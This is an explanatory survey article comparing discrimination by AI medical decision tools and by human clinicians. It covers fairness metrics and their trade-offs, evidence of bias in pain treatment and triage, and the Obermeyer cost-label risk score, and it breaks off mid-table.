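# Are AI medical decision systems less discriminatory than human clinicians?

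## What counts as discrimination in a medical decision, and how to compare two deciders

Doctors and nurses decide whom to see first, what a scan shows, who gets a scarce bed and which treatment to recommend. Software is now used in all of these decisions, and Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, describe two opposed expectations about how it will affect fairness. Clinicians treat patients of different race and sex differently, so a program that applies one rule to everybody might remove any difference that comes from prejudice. But such programs usually learn from records of past care that clinicians produced, and computer scientists have found that predictive software can unintentionally make decisions unfair.

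Medical decision software comes in several kinds. A risk score combines facts about a patient into a probability. SCORE2, a European score, estimates the chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. An image reader is trained on many scans or photographs. Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment, for example, detects diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. Both kinds usually learn to predict a label, the recorded outcome that the developers chose as the target. A large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in words. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) counts even a fixed age for starting cancer screening as an algorithm, because a rule that simple can also serve one group worse than another.

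### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference between groups of patients in care or outcome, whatever its cause. Discrimination is treating a group worse when differences in medical need do not justify it, whether or not anyone intends it. A hospital that admits 30% of its older emergency patients and 10% of its younger ones has a disparity, which may well be justified because the older patients are probably sicker. The hospital discriminates if it admits older patients more often than younger ones who are just as ill and would benefit just as much.

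The literature sometimes draws these distinctions differently. The National Academies' *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report requested by the US Congress, used "disparity" to mean racial and ethnic differences in quality of care that remain after accounting for access, clinical need, patients' preferences and the appropriateness of the treatment. A "disparity" in the older American literature is therefore often smaller than the total difference between groups, and gives more reason to suspect unfair treatment. The report used "discrimination" to mean differences that result from bias, prejudice, stereotyping and uncertainty in the clinical encounter. Its follow-up, *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), mostly replaces "disparities" with "inequities". More treatment is also not always better treatment. *Unequal Treatment* cites the example of amputation, which Black Medicare patients underwent 3.6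 times as often as white patients.

Discrimination can arise from treating like patients differently, which lawyers call disparate treatment. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) gives the example of clinicians who undertreat Black patients' pain because they believe Black people tolerate pain better. Discrimination can also arise when the same rule for everyone harms some groups more than others, which is called disparate impact. Chakradeo and colleagues cite mammography in the United States, where screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to detect breast cancer at similar rates. A single starting age therefore leads to later diagnoses for Black patients, even though it doesn't mention race.

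Whether disparate treatment or unequal outcomes matter more is partly a question of values. Paulus and Kent contrast two aims of antidiscrimination law: stopping deciders from classifying people by race or sex, and reducing inequality between groups. Someone who holds only the first aim can accept a large gap in outcomes, provided that the decider did not classify patients this way. To show disparate treatment, a researcher must show that the patient's identity *caused* the decision, and Paulus and Kent point out that ordinary records cannot establish this without assumptions that nobody can check. For example, two patients whose records look alike may have differed in something that the doctor saw but did not write down.

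Paulus and Kent also doubt that every medical prediction raises a question of fairness. When a doctor and a patient are deciding on a statin, both want an accurate estimate of risk, rather than a high or low one. Paulus and Kent call such predictions non-polar. A prediction is polar when one end of the scale leads to something patients generally want, such as a donor organ or an intensive-care bed, or something they dread, such as involuntary commitment or a child-abuse inquiry. They think it is enough to check a non-polar prediction's accuracy in each group, but for polar ones they would also examine how the model distributes the benefit or burden. The distinction is useful, but they admit it is not always easy to apply, since one formula for kidney function can guide both a drug dose and a place on a transplant list.

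### Counting the errors

Most measures of fairness start from a table of counts. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 200 patients in A and 100 in B have an illness. The share of a group that is ill is its base rate, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. A decider, human or machine, flags some patients as ill. In both groups, it flags 75% of the patients who are ill, and 60% of the patients it flags are actually ill.

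| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 25 |
| Healthy but flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 700 | 850 |
| False negative rate (missed, out of all the ill) | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate (flagged, out of all the healthy) | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 6.7% | 2.9% |

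The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom a decider judges healthy. In the table it is zero. Studies of chest X-rays often compute it from false positive rates, which can confuse newcomers. For example, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained their programs to predict the label "no finding", which means that the image shows no disease. A "positive" answer therefore means that the program judged the patient healthy, and the *false positive* rate is the share of ill patients whom it judged healthy.

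A risk score is calibrated if its stated risks match the actual rates of illness in every group, so that 20% of patients given a risk of 20% are ill. The table shows a weaker property called predictive parity, which means that flagged patients are equally likely to be ill in A and B (60% in both). Predictive parity doesn't cover unflagged patients, who are more than twice as likely to be ill in A as in B.

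Is the decider fair? An ill patient has the same chance of detection in either group, but a healthy patient in A is more than twice as likely as one in B to face needless tests and worry. This difference follows from the base rates, and nothing in the example suggests prejudice or carelessness.

### Why the measures conflict

The formal work on this began in criminal justice. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct, and that ProPublica's followed from Northpointe's because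 the recorded rates of reoffending differed, at 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white ones.

Her argument takes a few lines. Call the base rate *p*, the false negative rate FNR, the false positive rate FPR, and the share of flagged people who have the condition PPV (for positive predictive value). In a group of *N* people, *pN* are ill, and the decider catches (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of healthy people, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

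FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate for group A is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%. For group B, the first factor is 0.111 instead of 0.25, so the rate is 5.6%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

A decider could make the two groups' false positive rates equal, but its decisions would become less accurate in one group. If it raised B's rate to A's 12.5% while still catching 75% of B's ill patients, it would flag more than twice as many healthy people in B, and only 40% of the patients it flagged there would be ill. If it instead lowered A's rate to B's 5.6%, with 60% of the patients it flagged in A still being ill, it would catch only a third of A's ill patients, compared with three quarters of B's.

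Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that need not have a cut-off. Their three conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its ill members and *x* that of its healthy members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). If the base rates differ, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. The three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

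The theorem makes no assumption about who or what assigns the scores, so it applies to a panel of doctors as well as to a program. If a study finds that an imperfect AI image reader fails one fairness measure for a disease whose frequency differs between the groups, that result doesn't by itself show that the AI differs from a radiologist. The study has to apply the same measure to both.

Two methods partly get around this problem. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated system can equalise one kind of error between groups, such as the false negative rate, but that the result is no better than randomising a percentage of an existing system's predictions. Few doctors would want to tell a patient that their prediction might have been randomised. The other method is to set a separate cut-off for each group. In a computed example with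 base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) equalises the false positive rates at 26.9% by lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate. Two patients with the same estimated risk can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups, which is disparate treatment.

The choice of measure can reverse which group appears to be disadvantaged. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that their 2021 X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in women and in young patients. But among patients given a "no finding" result, women were less often ill than men, and the young less often than the old. They attribute this to prevalence, since few people under 20 in the data were sick and a "no finding" result for them was usually correct.

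Medicine has no agreed measure of discrimination. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 came from work aimed at health care, and just one weighed the clinical benefit of correct flags against the harm of wrong ones. The sensible way to choose a measure is to start from the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and that calibration matters most for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) applies the false negative standard to UTICalc, a risk score for urinary infections in children. By that standard, a child who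 has an infection should have the same chance of a high-risk result regardless of race. Matos and colleagues also report the view that the goal should be an acceptable minimum of accuracy for every group rather than exact equality.

### What a fair comparison needs

Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* that algorithms should be compared on the same independent test set, representative of the intended patients, using the same metrics. The same applies when comparing an algorithm with a person. If a hospital's doctors and a program are tested on different patients, their error rates will differ simply because the patients do.

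Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) come close to this standard in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They compared CheXzero, a program trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, with three board-certified radiologists on the same 666 chest X-rays. The program had larger gaps in underdiagnosis between demographic groups than the radiologists did. The study's design also illustrates other problems that can arise in such comparisons.

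One difficulty in comparing a clinician with a program is that they may have different information. Giving a radiologist an image with no history is fair to the program, but it tests only how well the radiologist reads images. It leaves out the rest of practice, including conversation, which may introduce prejudice as well as useful facts. Studies of real past decisions have the opposite problem, because the human may have seen things that the record does not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem when the outcome is also known only for the people the human selected. Without further assumptions, its method gives a range of possible answers. A single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same record, selection was unrelated to the outcome.

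Because that outcome is missing, the standard of truth must not come from the clinicians being judged, and this is the requirement that studies most easily break. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a program trained on such data estimates how likely a condition is among people whom a human already chose to investigate, not among everyone. In hospitals, developers often fill in the missing outcomes by counting untested patients as healthy.

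Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared how often Black and White emergency patients were tested at two American teaching hospitals, after matching them on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. At the Boston hospital, White patients received a blood culture in 10.3% of visits and Black patients in 9.5%. The rates for a complete blood count were 63.0% for White patients and 61.3% for Black patients. Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a marker of heart damage, at 19.3% against 17.2%. The differences are small, and the study could not establish their cause.

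A biased standard for who has a disease can hide doctors' errors. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with a bloodstream infection, and doctors order cultures for 90 in one group and 80 in the other. If the culture result defines the truth, the record shows 90 and 80 infections with none missed, so the doctors appear faultless. A program that correctly flagged the 20 untested patients in the second group would be marked as raising 20 false alarms. Using a biopsy, a later outcome recorded for everybody or a separate panel of experts as the standard largely avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues used one set of radiologists' labels as the truth and judged separate readings by three radiologists against it. That method would still miss any errors that radiologists have in common.

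The threshold for calling a patient ill matters as much. A doctor who sends every patient for more tests misses nobody and has an underdiagnosis gap of zero, whatever the doctor believes about the groups. More generally, a cautious decider has fewer misses to distribute unequally. Yang and colleagues set CheXzero's cut-off at the point that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of ill patients caught) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). The radiologists used their own judgement and may well have been more cautious, which could explain some of the difference in gaps. A stricter test would be to set the program's cut-off so that it raises as many false alarms as the radiologists do, and then compare the misses. The same cut-off can also perform differently on different datasets. Kelly and colleagues cite a chest X-ray program whose specificity, at one fixed setting,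 ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

Finally, each group needs enough patients, and only the ill ones count when measuring underdiagnosis. In the worked example, the decider missed 50 of 200 ill patients in group A and 25 of 100 in group B, so the observed gap is zero, with a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction. Even a thousand patients per group therefore cannot rule out a serious gap. Matos and colleagues complain that studies rarely report such margins with their fairness measures. In one of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' datasets, the usual pattern reversed and patients over 80 fared worst, but the test set had only 37 images labeled "no finding" from that age group.

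The clinicians in these comparisons are also a sample, and often a very small one. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed studies that compared image-reading AI with experts. According to Physician's Weekly, the median number of experts was four, and 58 of the 81 non-randomised studies had a high risk of bias in the statistical sense, meaning flaws that can distort a result. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, found an average of 12 clinicians per model, ranging from 1 to 109. Three or four volunteers are too few to show much about how a profession treats its patients. Yang and colleagues also averaged the results of their three readers, which can hide opposite biases in individual readers.

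### Vignettes and counterfactual audits

Records rarely show why a clinician made a decision, so researchers often use invented patients. In a vignette experiment, they prepare a short written or filmed case, make copies that differ only in the patient's race, sex or income, and give the copies to clinicians at random. If the clinicians' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the patient's identity caused the difference. Observational data cannot provide this causal evidence of disparate treatment.

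Researchers use similar designs outside medicine. *Unequal Treatment* mentions the paired "testers" they send to lenders, landlords and employers. Another version changes only the name. As *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 that résumés with the name "Emily" or "Greg" drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with the name "Lakisha" or "Jamal".

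A counterfactual audit applies the same method to software. The auditor changes only the patient's stated or implied identity and checks whether the decision changes. This is much easier to do with software than with doctors. A doctor who reads the same case twice with a different name will guess the purpose, so each doctor usually gets one version, and the experiment shows the average effect across many doctors but nothing certain about any one of them. An auditor can give both versions to the same model in separate sessions, thousands of times. However, an LLM may change its answer when asked the identical question again, so the auditor has to measure this random variation before attributing a change to the patient's identity.

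Finding no difference proves little if the audit was small. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, which varied the names of physicians instead of patients, guarded against this by setting a rule in advance to claim equal treatment only if the data ruled out an effect larger than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Both directions matter because a model may copy human discrimination from its training text or overcorrect and favour the group that people usually disadvantage.

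Both designs have limits that affect how widely their results apply. A clinician answering a questionnaire doesn't face the time pressure of a full waiting room and may take more care than usual. A name used to signal race can also suggest income. And it is sometimes medically appropriate for the answer to change with the patient's identity. A thirty-year-old woman with abdominal pain should get a pregnancy test, for example, and a man should not, so both designs need cases in which identity doesn't affect what care the patient needs.

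An audit that changes only the patient's race can also miss some discrimination, because a program that never receives the patient's race will give the same answer each time. One American risk score used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and it gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were less sick. Researchers discovered this by comparing how ill the patients were at each score.

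## How clinicians' decisions differ between groups of patients

Much of the evidence on clinicians concerns pain. No laboratory test measures it, so a doctor or nurse has to judge how much pain a patient feels, and beliefs about the patient can affect that judgement.

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, gave 222 white American medical students and residents two written cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. The names and case notes made clear that one patient was Black and the other white, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. An opioid (a strong painkiller such as oxycodone) counted as correct because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had chosen one for each case.

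The participants then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of which were false. Half of them rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. That is a low threshold because it includes "possibly", and the average participant accepted only about 12% of the false statements. The false statement accepted most often was that Black people have thicker skin, which 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted.

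Participants with many false beliefs (one standard deviation above the average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and chose the correct drug less often for the Black patient, by 15 percentage points. Participants with few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and chose the correct drug equally often for both patients. The opposite differences in pain ratings cancelled out, and the sample as a whole showed no racial bias in either measure.

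The researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, so the experiment cannot show that the beliefs caused the lower ratings. The drug result is also fragile. When Hoffman and colleagues reanalysed it with two models designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the p-values were 0.061 and 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Deb and Rodman later repeated the experiment with language models in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (2024).

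### Pain treatment in practice

Records of real prescriptions show a gap between groups of patients more often than not. *Time to take stock* (Meghani et al., 2012) pooled twenty years of American studies. For pain that didn't come from injury or surgery, the odds ratio for an opioid prescription was 0.66 for Black patients compared with white patients. This means that if half of white patients get an opioid, about 40% of Black patients do.

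In *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (2024), Hirani, Benkli and colleagues combined that result with eleven later studies and found an odds ratio of 0.83 for Black patients, or about 45% against 50% on the same assumption, and 0.80 for Hispanic patients. This doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because the newer figure covers all kinds of pain and none of the later studies followed prescribing past 2016. Results also varied among the 15 groups of patients studied. Black patients were less likely to get opioids in seven groups and more likely in one, and there was no clear difference in the other seven. When Hirani and colleagues counted any painkiller, not only opioids, they found no significant gap.

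The racial gap in opioid prescribing varies with the complaint and the setting. *Racial Differences in Opiate Administration for Pain Relief* (2015) found no racial difference in opioid use for migraine or broken limbs at one emergency department. Among back-pain patients who received a painkiller, however, 50% of Black patients and 72% of white patients got an opioid. Perhaps doctors doubt patients more when no scan confirms the pain, although scans don't confirm migraine either, and the study found no gap there. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication*, a study of 94,422 pain-related visits to American primary care physicians between 1999 and 2019, found no difference between Black and white patients. Researchers writing in the Mississippi Free Press reported that, over almost the same years, emergency departments prescribed opioids more often to white patients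 and the gap hardly changed. Some of these gaps may reflect overprescribing to white patients as well as underprescribing to Black patients.

Women in emergency departments also tend to get less pain relief than men. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of women received a painkiller, compared with 67% of men, and 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Guzikevits and colleagues (2024), in *Sex bias in pain management decisions*, studied 21,851 emergency patients in two countries. Both male and female doctors prescribed less pain relief to women, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' own pain scores. According to King's College London, the gap appeared at every pain score and in every age group.

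Not every study finds that men receive more pain relief than women. *Variations in Prehospital Analgesic Use Based on Pain Etiology* (2025) found that for chest pain, ambulance crews gave painkillers to men more often than to women, but for suspected fractures they gave them to women more often. Statistical adjustment can also change the result. In *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* (2024), women on hospital wards received more opioids than men in the raw figures, but fewer once the researchers accounted for women's higher reported pain and other differences.

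### Errors in triage

Triage nurses decide how urgently each emergency patient needs care. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels that nurses assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals with the care patients then received. Undertriage meant giving a patient a lower priority than their condition required, for example assigning level 3 to someone who later needed a breathing tube. A visit counted as overtriage if a patient in level 2 or 3 used fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. Nurses made one of these errors in 32% of visits, and about nine in ten of the errors were overtriage.

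Undertriage rates calculated from the study's counts were 4.0% for Black patients and 3.1% for white patients, and 3.0% for women and 3.7% for men. These raw rates aren't adjusted for differences in age or illness. Nurses also overtriaged Black patients more often, in 35% of visits compared with 26% for white patients. Their triage of Black patients was therefore less accurate in both directions, which can't be explained only by nurses taking these patients less seriously. Some of the difference may come from judging triage by the care patients later received, because a correctly triaged patient counts as overtriaged if doctors then order too few tests.

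*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) provides clearer evidence of undertriage. In about 250,000 visits to seven emergency departments, Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent scores than white patients with the same main symptoms. Physicians then evaluated the Black and Hispanic patients more intensively, which is hard to explain if they were less ill.

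Results from other studies are mixed. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, undertriage rates among children with behavioural and mental health problems were 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for white children, and 10.4% for Spanish-speaking families and 8.3% for English-speaking ones. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (2026) found no clinically meaningful difference between women and men in over 30,000 visits to a Jerusalem hospital. But *Unequal Relief* (2026) found that among patients whose hearts weren't getting enough blood, women were less likely than men to get a high-priority score and received less morphine, though about as much fentanyl, another opioid.

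### How actively doctors treat women and men

A University of St Andrews review, *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026), covers a wider range of treatments, using 41 papers from 2018 to 2023. Of the 38 studies of past records, 33 found a significant difference in treatment between the sexes, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for other differences between patients. The most common finding was that women were less likely than men with similar clinical characteristics to get an invasive treatment. When doctors chose drugs instead, women were less likely to get the recommended ones.

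| Treatment | Adjusted odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Opening a narrowed heart artery (two studies) | 0.60 and 0.69 |
| Liver transplant (two studies) | 0.78 and 0.85 |
| Clozapine for schizophrenia that other drugs had not helped | 0.66 |
| Opioids from ambulance crews | 0.90 |
| Nineteen measures of diabetes care | 0.87 to 1.06, none significant |
| Drugs for dementia | 1.71 |

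Veenhuizen and O'Malley could not tell how much of the difference was unfair. Some differences may reflect patients' choices or sound medical reasons, and 13 of the 38 studies did not describe patients' other illnesses. The search terms included "gender bias" and "sex disparities", which probably made the search more likely to find studies that reported a difference. The 33 of 38 studies that found a difference therefore don't show that clinicians treat the sexes differently in most of what they do.

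In one study, doctors referred women with Parkinson's disease for possible deep brain stimulation, an implant that eases symptoms, much less often than they referred men (odds ratio 0.51). After referral, women were about as likely as men to have the operation. Among referred patients who didn't have it, their own preference was more often the reason for women than for men.

### Where the differences come from

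Some clinicians act on false beliefs. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found that nurses, nursing students and members of the public assumed that Black people feel less pain. They traced this assumption to ideas about status and hardship rather than race itself. Education may help with such beliefs. In Hoffman and colleagues' sample, third-year students accepted about 5% of the false statements on average, compared with 15% for first-years, although the study did not follow the same students over time.

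Clinicians can also stereotype patients without holding false beliefs about biology. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (2026) reviewed six articles on how a patient's sex affects the assessment of pain. Clinicians more often saw women's pain as exaggerated, emotional or less urgent, especially when they found no physical cause, though one article reported that they considered women credible. Some stereotypes are partly accurate but still do harm. The Swiss medical students in *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students* (2026) were less likely to ask women than men about alcohol. Alcohol dependence is more common among Swiss men, but students who don't ask women about alcohol will miss those who are dependent on it.

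Clinicians may rely more on stereotypes under time pressure. Stepanikova (2012), in *Racial-Ethnic Biases, Time Pressure, and Medical Decisions*, asked 81 physicians to assess a case of chest pain, some of them under time pressure. Physicians with stronger implicit bias against Black and Hispanic people gave those patients a less serious diagnosis, but only when hurried. A fixed routine can limit the harm from a hasty judgement. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, found that undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 18 minutes longer for a clinician to order medication to protect it. Undertriaged heart-attack patients waited no longer for an electrocardiogram, because nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol for ordering one quickly.

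Bias can also pass from one clinician to another through the patient's notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between language that doubts, blames or maligns a patient. A doctor might write that a patient "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10 instead of that he still has 10/10 pain, or call him "noncompliant" with his medication instead of explaining that he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The next doctor may read these judgements before meeting the patient. In *Do Words Matter?* (Goddu and colleagues, 2018), 413 medical students and residents read one of two notes about the same Black man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used stigmatising language. Those who read that note had more negative attitudes towards him and treated his pain less aggressively.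 A clinician with no prejudice of their own could therefore still give worse care because of what a colleague wrote.

Other differences come from unequal access, which no single clinician controls. *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021* found that, among the most deprived American communities, mostly non-white ones received 42% less opioid medication than mostly white ones. Even if a doctor writes two patients the same prescription, one may struggle to fill it. Differences in hospital quality can also create gaps between groups. Suppose one hospital undertriages 2% of its patients and another 6%, and neither treats any group differently. If three quarters of Black patients and one quarter of white patients go to the second hospital, and the rest go to the first, 5% of Black patients and 3% of white patients will be undertriaged.

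### Evidence that individual bias is small or absent

Vignette experiments often find much smaller differences than appear in the records. In the most famous one, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman et al., 1999), 720 primary care physicians watched filmed interviews with actors who described chest pain. They then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's vessels to look for blockages. The odds ratio for referral was 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients, and also 0.6 for women compared with men. Many readers exaggerated this result, and news reports took it to mean that doctors were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women.

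Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch corrected that reading later the same year in *Misunderstandings about the Effects of Race and Sex on Physicians' Referrals for Cardiac Catheterization*. Physicians had referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of Black patients, so they were about 7% less likely to refer a Black patient. When most people get a referral, an odds ratio makes a modest difference look large. The odds of referral were 9.6 (90.6/9.4) for white patients and 5.5 (84.7/15.3) for Black patients, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 0.6. Physicians had referred white men, white women and Black men at the same rate of 90.6%, and only Black women at a lower rate, 78.8%. That is still a serious gap for Black women, but the experiment gives no evidence of bias against Black men or white women.

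Later vignette studies have had mixed results. Young and Matthews cite one on back pain in which only female clinicians rated antidepressants and mental-health referral more highly for female patients than for male patients. In a Stanford trial that showed physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, their initial answers were more often correct when the patient was a Black woman than when the patient was a white man.

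Tests of implicit bias don't predict decisions well either. The implicit association test measures how quickly people pair words or faces, such as Black faces with unpleasant words. In *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias on Clinical Decision Making*, Dehon and colleagues (2017) reviewed nine studies and concluded that many physicians implicitly prefer white people, but that this doesn't appear to affect their clinical decisions. Hoffman and colleagues similarly noted that in earlier pain research, neither implicit nor openly stated racial attitudes predicted bias. They noted one exception outside pain care, where implicit attitudes predicted physicians' recommendations of clot-dissolving treatment.

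Records show larger gaps than experiments, possibly because much of the disparity comes from access, unmeasured differences between patients and other causes that a vignette removes, or because clinicians take more care in an experiment. Both explanations are probably partly true. In Guzikevits and colleagues' vignette experiment, nurses did judge women's pain as less intense than men's, as the emergency records would suggest, but only 109 nurses took part.

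### Which clinicians to compare with

Whether software is less biased than clinicians depends on which clinicians it is compared with. Among Hoffman and colleagues' trainees, the average racial difference in pain ratings was close to zero. A program that rated Black patients' pain a quarter of a point too low would look worse than that average, but better than the trainees with many false beliefs. In the 2023 study by Sax and colleagues, undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, while the overall rate for Black patients was only 1.3 times that for white patients.

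One study in the St Andrews review found that hospital teams allocating advanced treatments for heart failure were more likely to choose women when they worked well together, and more likely to choose men when they worked badly. The level of human bias therefore varies between clinicians and teams, and with the task and the setting. A hospital considering a triage program should compare it with its own nurses on the same kind of patients, looking at both the nurses' average bias and how much it varies between them.

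## How prediction targets, race terms and faulty measurements create bias

Software that learns from medical records can reproduce the differences between groups in those records, even if its designers aren't prejudiced. The outcome it predicts may mean something different for Black and white patients. The designers may have included race in its formula, or an instrument that supplies its data may work less well on dark skin.

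### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Companies usually keep the workings of such products secret, but the researchers had the score's inputs and outputs, the outcome it predicted, and data on the patients' later health. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

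The extra help came from a care management programme that gave patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospital gave them to the patients it expected to need the most care. It automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital showed their doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

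The software calculated each patient's score from a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. The developers deliberately left out race. They trained the software to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital treated high predicted spending as a sign of high medical need.

Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people cost more on average and one aim of the programme was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to measure accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one.

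The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores it cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the score was calibrated for cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, or 26.3% more. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure, more severe kidney failure and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

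Both findings can be true because the hospital and other providers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. A Black patient with five conditions might therefore cost as much as a White patient with four, and a program that predicts cost correctly would give both patients the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the actual costs differed.

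Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish why spending differed. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get transport, time off work or childcare. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and planned surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some got care late. Distrust of the health system and bias among doctors are other possible causes. To the extent that doctors' bias contributed, past undertreatment lowered Black patients' scores and made them less likely to get help in future.

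### What happened when researchers changed the label

The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no real program could know in advance, so the result is better as a measure of the bias than as a prediction of what fixing it would achieve.

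In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on different labels. They built all three the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. One program predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

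| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
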